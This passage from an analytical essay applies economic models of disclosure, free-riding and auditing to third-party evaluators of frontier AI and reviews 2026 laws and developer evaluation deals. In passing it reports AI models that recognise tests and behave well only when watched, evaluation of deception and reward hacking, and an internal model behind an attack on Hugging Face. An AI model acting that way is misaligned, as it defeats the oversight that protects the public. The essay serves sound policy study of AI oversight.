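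Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the evaluators' errors are independent given the truth about the model. This condition often fails, and the failure matters most for clean reports. In the running example, an evaluator that searches seriously half the time finds 40% of dangerous models. The next table shows what a second evaluator adds.

| Who reports | Dangerous models with only clean reports | Chance of danger |
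|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 120 | 13.0% |
| Two independent evaluators | 72 | 8.3% |
| Two evaluators with the same blind spots | 120 | 13.0% |
| Two evaluators that each halve their effort | 128 | 13.8% |

The stricter regulator, which accepts at most a 10% chance of danger, can permit release only in the second row. In the last row, the regulator is worse off with two clean reports than with one.

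### Shared blind spots

Evaluators can miss the same dangers because they use the same benchmarks, trained under the same people or received the same restricted access. For example, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them both. Two teams that use the same AI model to read transcripts will probably also share its mistakes.

A weak second evaluator with different methods can be more useful than a strong one that uses the same methods as the first. After the first evaluator's full search, 40 of the 840 models with clean reports are still dangerous. A second evaluator that repeats the same search finds none of them. One that catches only 30% of what the first missed would find 12, lowering the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous from 4.8% to 3.4%.

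### Leaving the work to someone else

Two evaluators are better than one only if they don't cut their effort too much. In the running example, each must make at least 56% of the effort it would make alone.

Whether they do depends partly on who gets the credit. Suppose the regulator releases models by default and search costs vary as in the earlier example, with each evaluator's costs unrelated to the other's. An evaluator working alone searches half the time if it gains about 3.1 from finding a danger. With two evaluators, the outcome depends on what each gains when both find the same danger.

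| What each evaluator cares about | How often each searches | Chance of danger after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| That somebody finds the danger | 36% | 11.3% |
| Credit, which they split if both find it | 42% | 10.0% |
| Credit, which each receives in full | 50% | 8.3% |

An evaluator that cares only about the mission has the most reason to leave the work to a colleague. A pair of evaluators still does better than a lone evaluator in all three rows, so the halved effort in the earlier table is a pessimistic case. A regulator that can reward findings of hard evidence should pay each finder in full, even if that means paying twice when both find the same danger.

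### The case for opposed evaluators

Milgrom and Roberts argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between the parties supplying information can replace a decision maker's own knowledge and shrewdness if those parties have sufficiently opposed interests.

In the earlier example, the safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a credulous regulator takes silence to mean 0.5, a developer-friendly evaluator that has the score 90% of the time will publish only scores above 0.5, so the regulator sees 45% of scores. Adding a rival with the opposite incentive, which also has a 90% chance of holding the same score and publishes anything below 0.5, raises that to 90%. When neither evaluator publishes, the score now averages 0.5, as the regulator assumed.

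Opposed evaluators can also be cheaper to motivate. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision maker who needs evidence on both sides of a question but can tie pay only to the final decision. Suppose one search could show that a model's safeguards are too weak, and another that they are stricter than necessary. Each search costs 1 unit and succeeds 40% of the time. The regulator changes the safeguards only if it has evidence for one side and none for the other.

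An evaluator that investigates one side earns a bonus if the decision goes that way, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 covers its costs, so two such evaluators cost 2 units on average. A single evaluator that investigates both sides needs a larger bonus, because the result of its second search may cancel the result of the first. It would earn a bonus for changing the safeguards 40% of the time with one search and 48% of the time with two. The bonus has to be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, which brings the average cost to 6 units. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough.

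*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that pay for the information itself, and finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. This finding fits evaluators with a mission, who would do part of the work without pay.

With soft evidence, the direction of each evaluator's bias is crucial. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two perfectly informed experts who advise a decision maker one after the other. If both lean the same way, consulting both is no better than consulting the less biased one alone. If they lean opposite ways, consulting both always helps, and allowing rebuttals can lead them to reveal everything they know. By this reasoning, if two organisations both want stricter safeguards than the regulator does, their opinions together are worth little more than the opinion of the less biased one, though the regulator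 could still learn more from their combined hard evidence than from either's alone.

*Regulation with Interested Experts* (Johnston, 2012) shows how a regulator with opposing preferences limits an expert's exaggeration. Its analysis applies to a rival that knows which AI models are dangerous but can't prove it, and a lenient regulator that refuses a model only if the chance of danger is at least 25%. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the rival warns about all 200 and about 600 of the 800 safe ones, so a model it warns about has a 25% chance of being dangerous. With any more false alarms, that chance would fall below 25% and the regulator would ignore the warnings.

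Suppose the regulator also consults a developer-friendly evaluator, which falsely reassures it about 40% of the dangerous models. The two evaluators now disagree about only 80 dangerous models, so the rival can raise false alarms about only 240 safe ones. Both warn about the other 120 dangerous models and reassure the regulator about the other 560 safe ones, so it is certain about those 680. Its total harm falls from 600 to 240. Johnston adds that the arrangement generally works only if someone pays at least one expert for reporting against that expert's own interest. His paper is an unfinished conference draft, so its results deserve some caution.

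### When another evaluator makes things worse

In the model in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), an expert gathers less evidence when others gather more, and a decision maker may prefer one biased expert to several, even if the others lean the opposite way. Opposed experts have no shared goal, so their reduced effort is not free-riding, though it resembles it.

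Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) explain the mechanism more fully in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. Suppose a developer-friendly evaluator has evidence that a model is 80% likely to be safe, and the regulator would put the chance at 50% if the evaluator said nothing. Publishing would then raise the regulator's estimate by 30 percentage points. Now suppose another evaluator has a 50% chance of establishing the truth for everyone. If it succeeds, the first evaluator's report makes no difference, so the average gain from publishing falls to 15 points. If the burden of legal review and lost goodwill is equivalent to 20 points, the first evaluator would publish if it were the only one, but stays silent when there is a second. The second evaluator's motives don't matter, since it reveals the truth whenever it succeeds, whichever side it favors.

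The effect reverses if the evaluator loses something by hiding evidence rather than by publishing it. Suppose its evidence puts the chance of safety at only 30%. Staying silent gains it 20 points if it is alone and 10 if the other evaluator is also working. If it loses the equivalent of 15 points by hiding the evidence, it hides it when alone and publishes it when the other evaluator is also working. Penalties can create such a loss. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

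AI evaluators who publish their findings today often have to argue over redactions and risk losing access, while those who stay silent may face few consequences. Under these conditions, adding evaluators could make each one less candid. The regulator should first make sure that evaluators can report findings easily and face consequences for hiding them.

Penalties for hiding evidence can be too strong, however, because an evaluator that can't hide bad results may not look for any, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, find that more freedom to conceal can therefore lead to more disclosure. A regulator that penalizes evaluators for hiding results also needs to require a minimum set of tests.

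*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a separate problem with soft advice. A leader chooses between a loyal adviser and a better-informed one whose preferences are further from the leader's. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the leader and each adviser receive one yes-or-no signal about it. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser with a small bias stays honest because a lie would move the decision too far. When the leader hears from more people, each report moves the decision less, so lying becomes safer.

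A sole informed adviser is honest as long as its bias is at most 0.125. If the leader also consults someone equally well informed, that limit falls to 0.10. One honest adviser reduces the leader's expected loss by 25%, and two would reduce it by 40%. But an adviser with a bias of 0.11 is honest only if it advises alone, so the leader has to choose between keeping that adviser honest and consulting a second one.

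When the informed adviser's bias is small, the leader does best to consult both advisers. As the bias grows, it becomes better to drop the loyal adviser, which keeps the informed one honest, and eventually to consult only the loyal one. A government that relies on the opinions of a specialised but somewhat biased evaluator might therefore be worse off if it adds a more loyal but less expert one. The argument doesn't apply to attacks that others can rerun. Migrow and colleagues also suspect that the conclusion would reverse if advisers cared about their reputations, because the leader could compare their reports.

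### Order of reporting and access

An evaluator that reads another evaluator's report first may simply agree with it. Suppose that two evaluators each have evidence that is right 75% of the time, and the first honestly reports that a model is safe. The chance of danger falls from 20% to 7.7%. If the second evaluator's evidence points to danger, the chance returns to 20%, but "safe" is still the better guess. If the second evaluator wants to be proved right, it will agree with the first, and the stricter regulator will permit a release that it would have refused if it had seen all the evidence.

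The regulator can prevent this by requiring separate, sealed reports. It can then give each evaluator the other's report and ask for a rebuttal, the stage at which Krishna and Morgan find opposed experts most useful. Rebuttals also let each evaluator point out tests that the other left out.

Choosing between separate and shared access is harder. Milgrom and Roberts's argument works best when opposed evaluators hold the same evidence, because either can then expose what the other hides. But evaluators that work from the same transcripts all miss whatever the transcripts leave out, and a developer that selects the transcripts can mislead all of them at once. Separate access gives the regulator independent evidence but makes evaluators less able to expose what others hide. Kartik and colleagues (2026) show that when evaluators' evidence is independent and neither publishing nor hiding it carries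 any expense or penalty, each discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

A regulator could first give evaluators separate access, then share the raw evidence once they have sealed their reports. That would take more of the developer's time and expose its secrets to more people.

### Checking the evaluators

A regulator can also test the model itself and act on an evaluator's warning only if its own test also flags the model. Johnston's formulas imply that such checks make experts less honest, although he claims in his abstract that even imperfect checks make them more honest. If the lenient regulator's test flags 60% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, the rival can warn falsely about 90% of safe models instead of 75%, because the test will filter out some of the false alarms. If the test flags 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones, the rival warns about every model.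 The better test still cuts the regulator's total harm from 600 to 350, but that gain comes entirely from the regulator's own testing.

Unlike Johnston's expert, the auditor in *Audit the Auditors* suffers an extra penalty when a check contradicts it, and it works harder when checks are better informed. The paper compares two systems from American accounting. Under peer review, other auditors see the report and then use their professional judgement to decide what to check. Under public inspection, a board established by the government commits to a level of checking beforehand. Inspection largely replaced peer review for public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

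The next table applies the model's formulas to illustrative costs and penalties. In this example, half of the audited projects are bad, and a failure is a bad project that gets past both the auditor and the check.

| Type of check | Share of audits that end in a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Peer reviewer with no information of its own | 27% |
| Inspector that commits in advance | 21% |
| Peer reviewer that can recognise every bad project | 7% |

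An uninformed reviewer does worse than the inspector because, once the auditor has finished, the report is probably correct and hardly seems worth checking. The auditor expects this and works less. With these numbers, peer review prevents more failures than inspection if reviewers recognise the truth in more than about 27% of cases.

When checks are expensive, committing to them in advance works better in the model, because a reviewer that decides afterwards is more likely to skip them. Open-ended searches of frontier models are costly to repeat, so a regulator might do well to set aside money for a fixed number of repeat searches before it sees any results, and let experts choose the methods. Gujarat's random rechecks worked on a similar principle.

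*Audit the Auditors* does not consider that reviewers may be lenient with colleagues who will later review them. This is a serious omission because there are so few frontier evaluators. The accounting studies the paper cites on inspections give mixed results, and some suggest that inspections have driven small firms out of the market. A similar effect would seriously harm a field of small AI evaluators.

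### What the regulator should study first

A regulator with limited staff must also decide which questions to investigate itself before asking for advice. Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that research on one question can change how honestly an adviser answers another.

In the main example, a company's headquarters asks a regional manager how ready the local suppliers are. The manager always wants a larger factory than headquarters does, especially if demand will be strong. A public forecast of strong demand therefore makes the manager's account of the suppliers less believable, even though the forecast contains no information about the suppliers. Similarly, an AI evaluator paid by its client might push harder for loose safeguards on a model that looks likely to earn the client a lot of money.

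The study can change how the conflict of interest varies across results, but it can't reduce the average conflict. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a smaller conflict lets the adviser use more categories honestly. In one of Jain and Roy's examples, a fully revealing study allows five categories after news of weak demand but only one after news of strong demand. The best study is vaguer and allows four categories after one result and two after the other.

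Headquarters can use the detailed forecast for its own decision and publish only the vaguer version, so it loses no information. A regulator could do the same with a study of a model's commercial prospects. If a neutral mediator passes on the advice, full publication is best. If the regulator has already committed to a rule for acting on the advice, it may do best with no study unless the conflict could be large.

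Choosing two distant levels of detail, as in that example, is best in only about one case in 25, and it reduces the decision maker's loss by at most about 10%. The calculation also requires everyone to know how the adviser's bias depends on demand. For a real regulator, the useful lesson is probably just to consider, before publishing research on what a model is worth, how the findings will affect the evaluators whose opinions it still needs.

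### Dividing the work between public and private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at who conducts audits in nine regulated fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, financial reporting and radio devices. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

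From this pattern, Stein and colleagues propose a division for frontier AI.

| Type of audit | Main evaluator |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical tests that need a view inside the model | Public bodies, with experts they appoint |
| Tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Company governance and information security | Private evaluators under public oversight |

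They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this, and suggest paying for it with public money and industry fees.

Stein and colleagues show how countries divide the work, but they don't show whether the division produces good audits. With only nine cases, they also can't separate the effect of risk from that of politics or history. Their proposal for information security is the least convincing part. They describe these audits as sensitive but would leave them mainly to private firms because the methods are well established.

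Assigning the stages of an audit to different bodies could limit the influence of any one evaluator's stake in the result. If a public body judges the evidence that a private firm collects, the firm has less room to slant the conclusion, though it can still leave evidence out. If the public body also chooses the tests, the firm can't use that choice to influence the result either. But if one body writes every test, all the evaluators share its blind spots.

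*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop tests. Governments can write the tests themselves, work with contractors or give grants to outside organisations, and AI companies can write their own. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing among developers, and recommends accreditation and public tools to support a varied market. A regulator worried about shared blind spots has reason to use tests from more than one of these sources for the same danger.

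### A panel of three

Suppose a regulator consults a firm that the developer pays, a non-profit that wants to prevent catastrophes, and a state institute. The numbers are again illustrative. The firm finds 72% of dangerous models but reports only half of what it finds, so it warns about 36%. The non-profit searches hard with limited access, finds 60%, and reports them all. The institute has the best access but only enough staff to search half the models, so it finds and reports 40%.

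If the evaluators work independently, only 31 of the 200 dangerous models get no warning. Each row of the table adds one failure to those in the rows above it.

| What goes wrong | Dangerous models with no warning | Chance of danger if nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the limits above | 31 | 3.7% |
| The institute relies on the others and stops searching | 51 | 6.0% |
| 30 dangerous models recognise every test and behave well | 74 | 8.4% |
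| The developer ends the non-profit's access | 139 | 14.8% |

The stricter regulator would permit release in the first three rows and refuse it in the last. If it didn't know that the institute had stopped searching, or that some models could recognise the tests, it would permit release with far too much confidence.

A regulator can correct several of these failures. It might get the firm to report everything it finds by choosing and paying the firm itself and rechecking a random share of its work. It can commit the institute to a set number of searches before the other reports arrive. A legal right of access would protect the non-profit. Even if all of this worked, 41 dangerous models would still escape a warning, so a model with no warning would have a 4.9% chance of being dangerous.

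Thirty of those 41 are the models that recognise tests. More evaluators using the same methods could find the other 11, but they could not lower the chance of danger below 3.6%. Lowering it further would take a different kind of evidence, perhaps from watching the model during training or in real use.

The regulator would still need to consider each evaluator's motives when reading its report. The firm may hope to get other work from the developer, and the institute's government may want a national company to succeed. The non-profit may leave out favourable results, so the regulator needs its test records as well as its report. None of the three has much reason to look for a harm that developers, donors and ministers all consider unimportant.

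## What do current rules for frontier AI audits do about evaluators' incentives?

To run that three-member panel well, a regulator would need the power to choose and pay evaluators, send them into a developer's offices and see their results. In late 2026, most frontier audits still happened because the developer had agreed to them, on terms it had helped write. New laws change this only partly. For each law or promise, it helps to ask who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator gets, who controls publication and what happens if the evaluator is wrong.

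### Laws and bills

Under the general rule in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign the code must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). MINT Research reports that the evaluators must also get adequate access, information and time. The duty falls on the developer, so the developer finds the evaluator and negotiates what "adequate" means.

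Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" and publish a summary. The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

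The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is dangerous. For example, the developer must publish a document describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a compliance audit would expose only 20% of the dangerous models in the running example. A clean audit would then lower the chance of danger from 20% to 16.7%, which would change neither regulator's decision. AVERI, itself an evaluator, endorsed the bill and might benefit from the demand that compulsory audits create, though that is no reason to think the law is bad.

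California regulates the evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 813, passed in September 2026, as the first American framework for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that a government recognises as fit to assess AI systems. To be designated, a candidate must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verification organisations must obtain this designation by 2028, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 does not require developers to use a designated evaluator. Screening should keep out the least competent candidates, but unless other rules prevent this, a developer could still hire several designated evaluators privately and publish only the most favourable report.

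Connecticut comes closest to making evaluators independent of developers. HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the state select up to five organisations for a pilot in which they assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Virginia has so far only passed a law to study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful.

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed two federal schemes as proposals. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925) would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft from June would give most of the licensing to CAISI, the government body that evaluates Chinese models. Frequent assessments would catch changes sooner. However, if developers chose among the licensed organisations, a client that needed two assessments a year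 would be worth more to keep, so evaluators would have more reason to avoid offending it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is one page long and not legally binding. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the accord contains no rules on how the reviews should work. Signatories can therefore design their own evaluation arrangements to meet their commitments. OpenAI has since presented its own evaluation programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

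### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

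On 13 October Reuters gave a different account of the negotiations. Two people familiar with them said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, because they feared reports could reveal trade secrets. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

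Both companies have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an evaluator who works inside two developers could carry information from one to the other. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and banning an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, an evaluation organisation could have only one such client at a time and would lose all its access if that client dropped it. METR has since agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so evidently no such ban applies to it as an organisation.

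Anthropic published clearer terms for outside evaluators two days after Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. METR has the most freedom to publish, while SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

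This order of events gives an evaluator an incentive to please the developer. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic will decide whether SecureBio gets better terms, and SecureBio's review of the August report will influence that decision. Anthropic may well reward rigour, and a trial period is sensible for a company about to show outsiders its most sensitive work. But readers of the August review have to allow for the possibility that SecureBio softened it to please Anthropic.

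The dispute did not stop METR from publishing. Its list of updates includes reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. The four assessors' terms differ a good deal.

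Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the terms Transluce accepted. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says these terms are not comparable to employee-like access. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

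Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could not tell the public. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning, but a regulator reading the public report would learn only about released models.

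Apollo Research has four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

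Access to employees matters because they can make an evaluator's search easier by saying where to look, but they may be afraid to do so. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who believe the two former employees may avoid evaluators. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

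Goodfire's position is the most unusual of the four. ITPro reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. This work is useful, but an evaluator that helps to fix a model has a reason to judge the result favourably. Accounting regulators pushed firms to separate auditing from consulting for much the same reason.

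OpenAI has its own reasons for caution, since a developer in court will worry about what outsiders write down. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It seems fair to say, as thezvi does, that people should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and also recognise that they fall short of Altman's promise.

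The table compares the arrangements. A dash marks a point that the provisions described above leave open.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | – | "Adequate" | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | – | Developer publishes a summary |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an evaluation; the state designates candidates | – | – | – |
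| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Commerce Department licenses candidates | – | – | – |
| White House accord | Developer | – | – | – |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models |

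Evaluators face few clear consequences for being wrong. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms contain no penalty for a mistaken report. The Illinois and EU duties fall on the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms, that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also want legal protection for evaluators who work in good faith and follow best practice. The two proposals belong together because evaluators might decline the hardest audits if any honest mistake could ruin them.

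### What counts as independence

Most proposals define independence mainly by money, but they set different limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial relationships, including shares in a developer or material revenue from it. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. The evaluators' own open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, lists minimum conditions that include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators have also called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company.

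Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and its business partner, shows how much these differences matter. It might pass a test of financial dependence because it is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic, but it would have much more trouble meeting a ban on other significant business with the company it evaluates. Dependence is arguably the wrong thing to measure, since a firm that could survive losing a client may still want very much to keep it.

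METR has the opposite problem. It takes no fee, so it looks independent by most financial tests, but it can't do this work without developers' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues therefore focus on the terms of the assessment. They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus any other information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction mattered. A named senior employee would have to review the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board.

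Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to these recommendations than OpenAI's pilots are, since the pilots last weeks or months. Charnock and colleagues justify embedding partly by pointing to inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The comparison supports their claim that such inspections are practical, but those inspectors typically work for a public authority that chooses them and gives them a legal right to enter, while embedded evaluators at AI companies are there with the company's permission. The paper does suggest escalating the most serious concerns to government as the practice matures, which would give evaluators somewhere to take a warning if the board ignored it.

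Kalkar and colleagues try to limit what a developer can claim from a favourable report. They want each finding to apply only to a defined version and use of a system, not to a developer or a family of models in general. It should also list what the evaluator excluded and lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions fail, but they want auditors to assess the company as a whole. Narrow findings are harder to misuse in advertising, but auditors who assess the whole company are more likely to notice a danger in a model that nobody submitted for testing.

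The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators work. Transluce says it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. Documenting these conditions makes reports from different evaluators easier to compare. Evaluation reports often leave out such details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they described their context. The average was 1.25 for what the report evaluated, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a zero doesn't imply a conflict of interest, and METR at least has since become much more open about its terms.

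### Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Disclosure is the most common remedy in these proposals. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call it the one constant across policies on conflicts of interest. It takes little effort and lets readers allow for a bias, but experiments suggest that they often allow for too little and that disclosure can make the bias worse.

In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for someone who then made a guess. The guesser earned more for accuracy, while an adviser with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was high. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated even when the guesser didn't know about it, and exaggerated far more when the guesser did. Guessers expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated how much, so disclosure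 left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that they also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected guessers to apply.

The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose an evaluator always searches and publishes 90% of the dangers it finds, while the regulator trusts it completely. The regulator thinks a clean report leaves a 4.8% chance of danger, and the true figure is 6.5%. Now the evaluator discloses that the developer pays it, and feels free to publish only half its findings. The regulator becomes more suspicious and assumes that it publishes 80%. It now puts the chance of danger at 8.3%, which is still below the stricter regulator's limit of 10%, so it permits release. The true figure is 13.0%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

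Unlike real evaluators, those advisers had no reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy added reputation in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Their 72 subjects played 29 rounds, half as advisers and half as investors. Two advisers each estimated the values of jars A and B, and each investor picked an adviser and then a jar. An adviser earned $0.75 whenever an investor picked them, plus $0.50 if the investor then chose jar A. Investors later learned the value of their jar, got a rough indication of the other's, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Other investors could see the average rating, and a one-star lead over the competing adviser raised the chance of being picked by about 32%.

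Advisers showed no measurable bias towards jar A when investors didn't know about the bonus for it, but when investors knew, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was jar A, on jars worth about $18. Investors didn't correct for this bias. Given the same estimates, they were about 12% less likely to choose jar B when they knew about the bonus, perhaps because some wanted to help the adviser earn it.

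Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation is effective against conflicts of interest and disclosure is not. The evidence for this broad conclusion is thin. Only 18 advisers took part in each version of the experiment, the bias with disclosure was only marginally significant in some tests, and finding no bias among so few people doesn't prove there was none. More importantly for audits, investors received feedback within minutes. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, an evaluator's reputation may not suffer for years, so the finding that reputation works may apply less well to audits than the finding that disclosure doesn't.

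Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Evaluators who slant a report probably seldom think they are lying. METR's investigators softened parts of their Hugging Face report for reasons they considered responsible, and they stood by its substance.

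Onuchic finds that a seller who can't commit in advance reveals more once buyers know its motives, but her setting differs from that of the experiments. Her sellers hold hard evidence, and her buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. The experiments used estimates of coins in a jar, which are soft evidence, and the buyers were ordinary people. Disclosing an evaluator's motives should therefore do more good when the evaluator gives an expert regulator attacks it can rerun than when it gives the public a general judgement that a model is safe.

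A regulator can also use a disclosure without guessing the size of the bias. It can reject the evaluator, recheck its work or commission a second opinion from someone with the opposite interest. A disclosure about the terms of an audit is easier to use than one about motives. When Transluce publishes a list of the access that OpenAI refused, readers learn which searches Transluce couldn't have done, and they can discount its clean results on those points without judging its motives.

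### The motives that remain

Current rules deal best with fees and shareholdings, though the Illinois law still lets the developer hire its own auditor. They do much less about evaluators' wish to be invited back. A legal right of access would weaken that motive, and the EU code goes some way towards such a right, but a developer that can choose among evaluators can still drop one that criticises it.

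Current rules rarely cover an evaluator's ties to the audited developer's competitors. A ban on owning shares in the developer, for example, doesn't cover shares in its rivals. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which hosts many models that compete with Anthropic's. Hugging Face might therefore look harder for faults, which could be an advantage, but readers of its evaluation should know about the interest. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, which might identify someone allied with a rival, but this also lets the company under examination judge who has a conflict.

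Financial rules don't cover ideological conflicts either. As a partial solution, Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers, rather than evaluators, decide which risks need independent evaluation. But the American laws and bills focus on catastrophic risk, so they would do little about other harms that evaluators and developers may both neglect.

The largest gap is in incentives for effort. None of the arrangements in the table pays evaluators for accuracy or sets aside money to repeat a random share of their work, as Gujarat's reform did. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more modest change that would help, treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Suppose an evaluator can complete a real search of only half the 1,000 models in the running example. If it must call every model either dangerous or clean, a model reported clean still has a 13.0% chance of being dangerous, and the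 stricter regulator refuses all the models. If it can label the unsearched half "insufficient evidence", that chance falls to 4.8% for the 420 models still reported clean. The regulator can then release those models, and total harm falls from 800 to 580.

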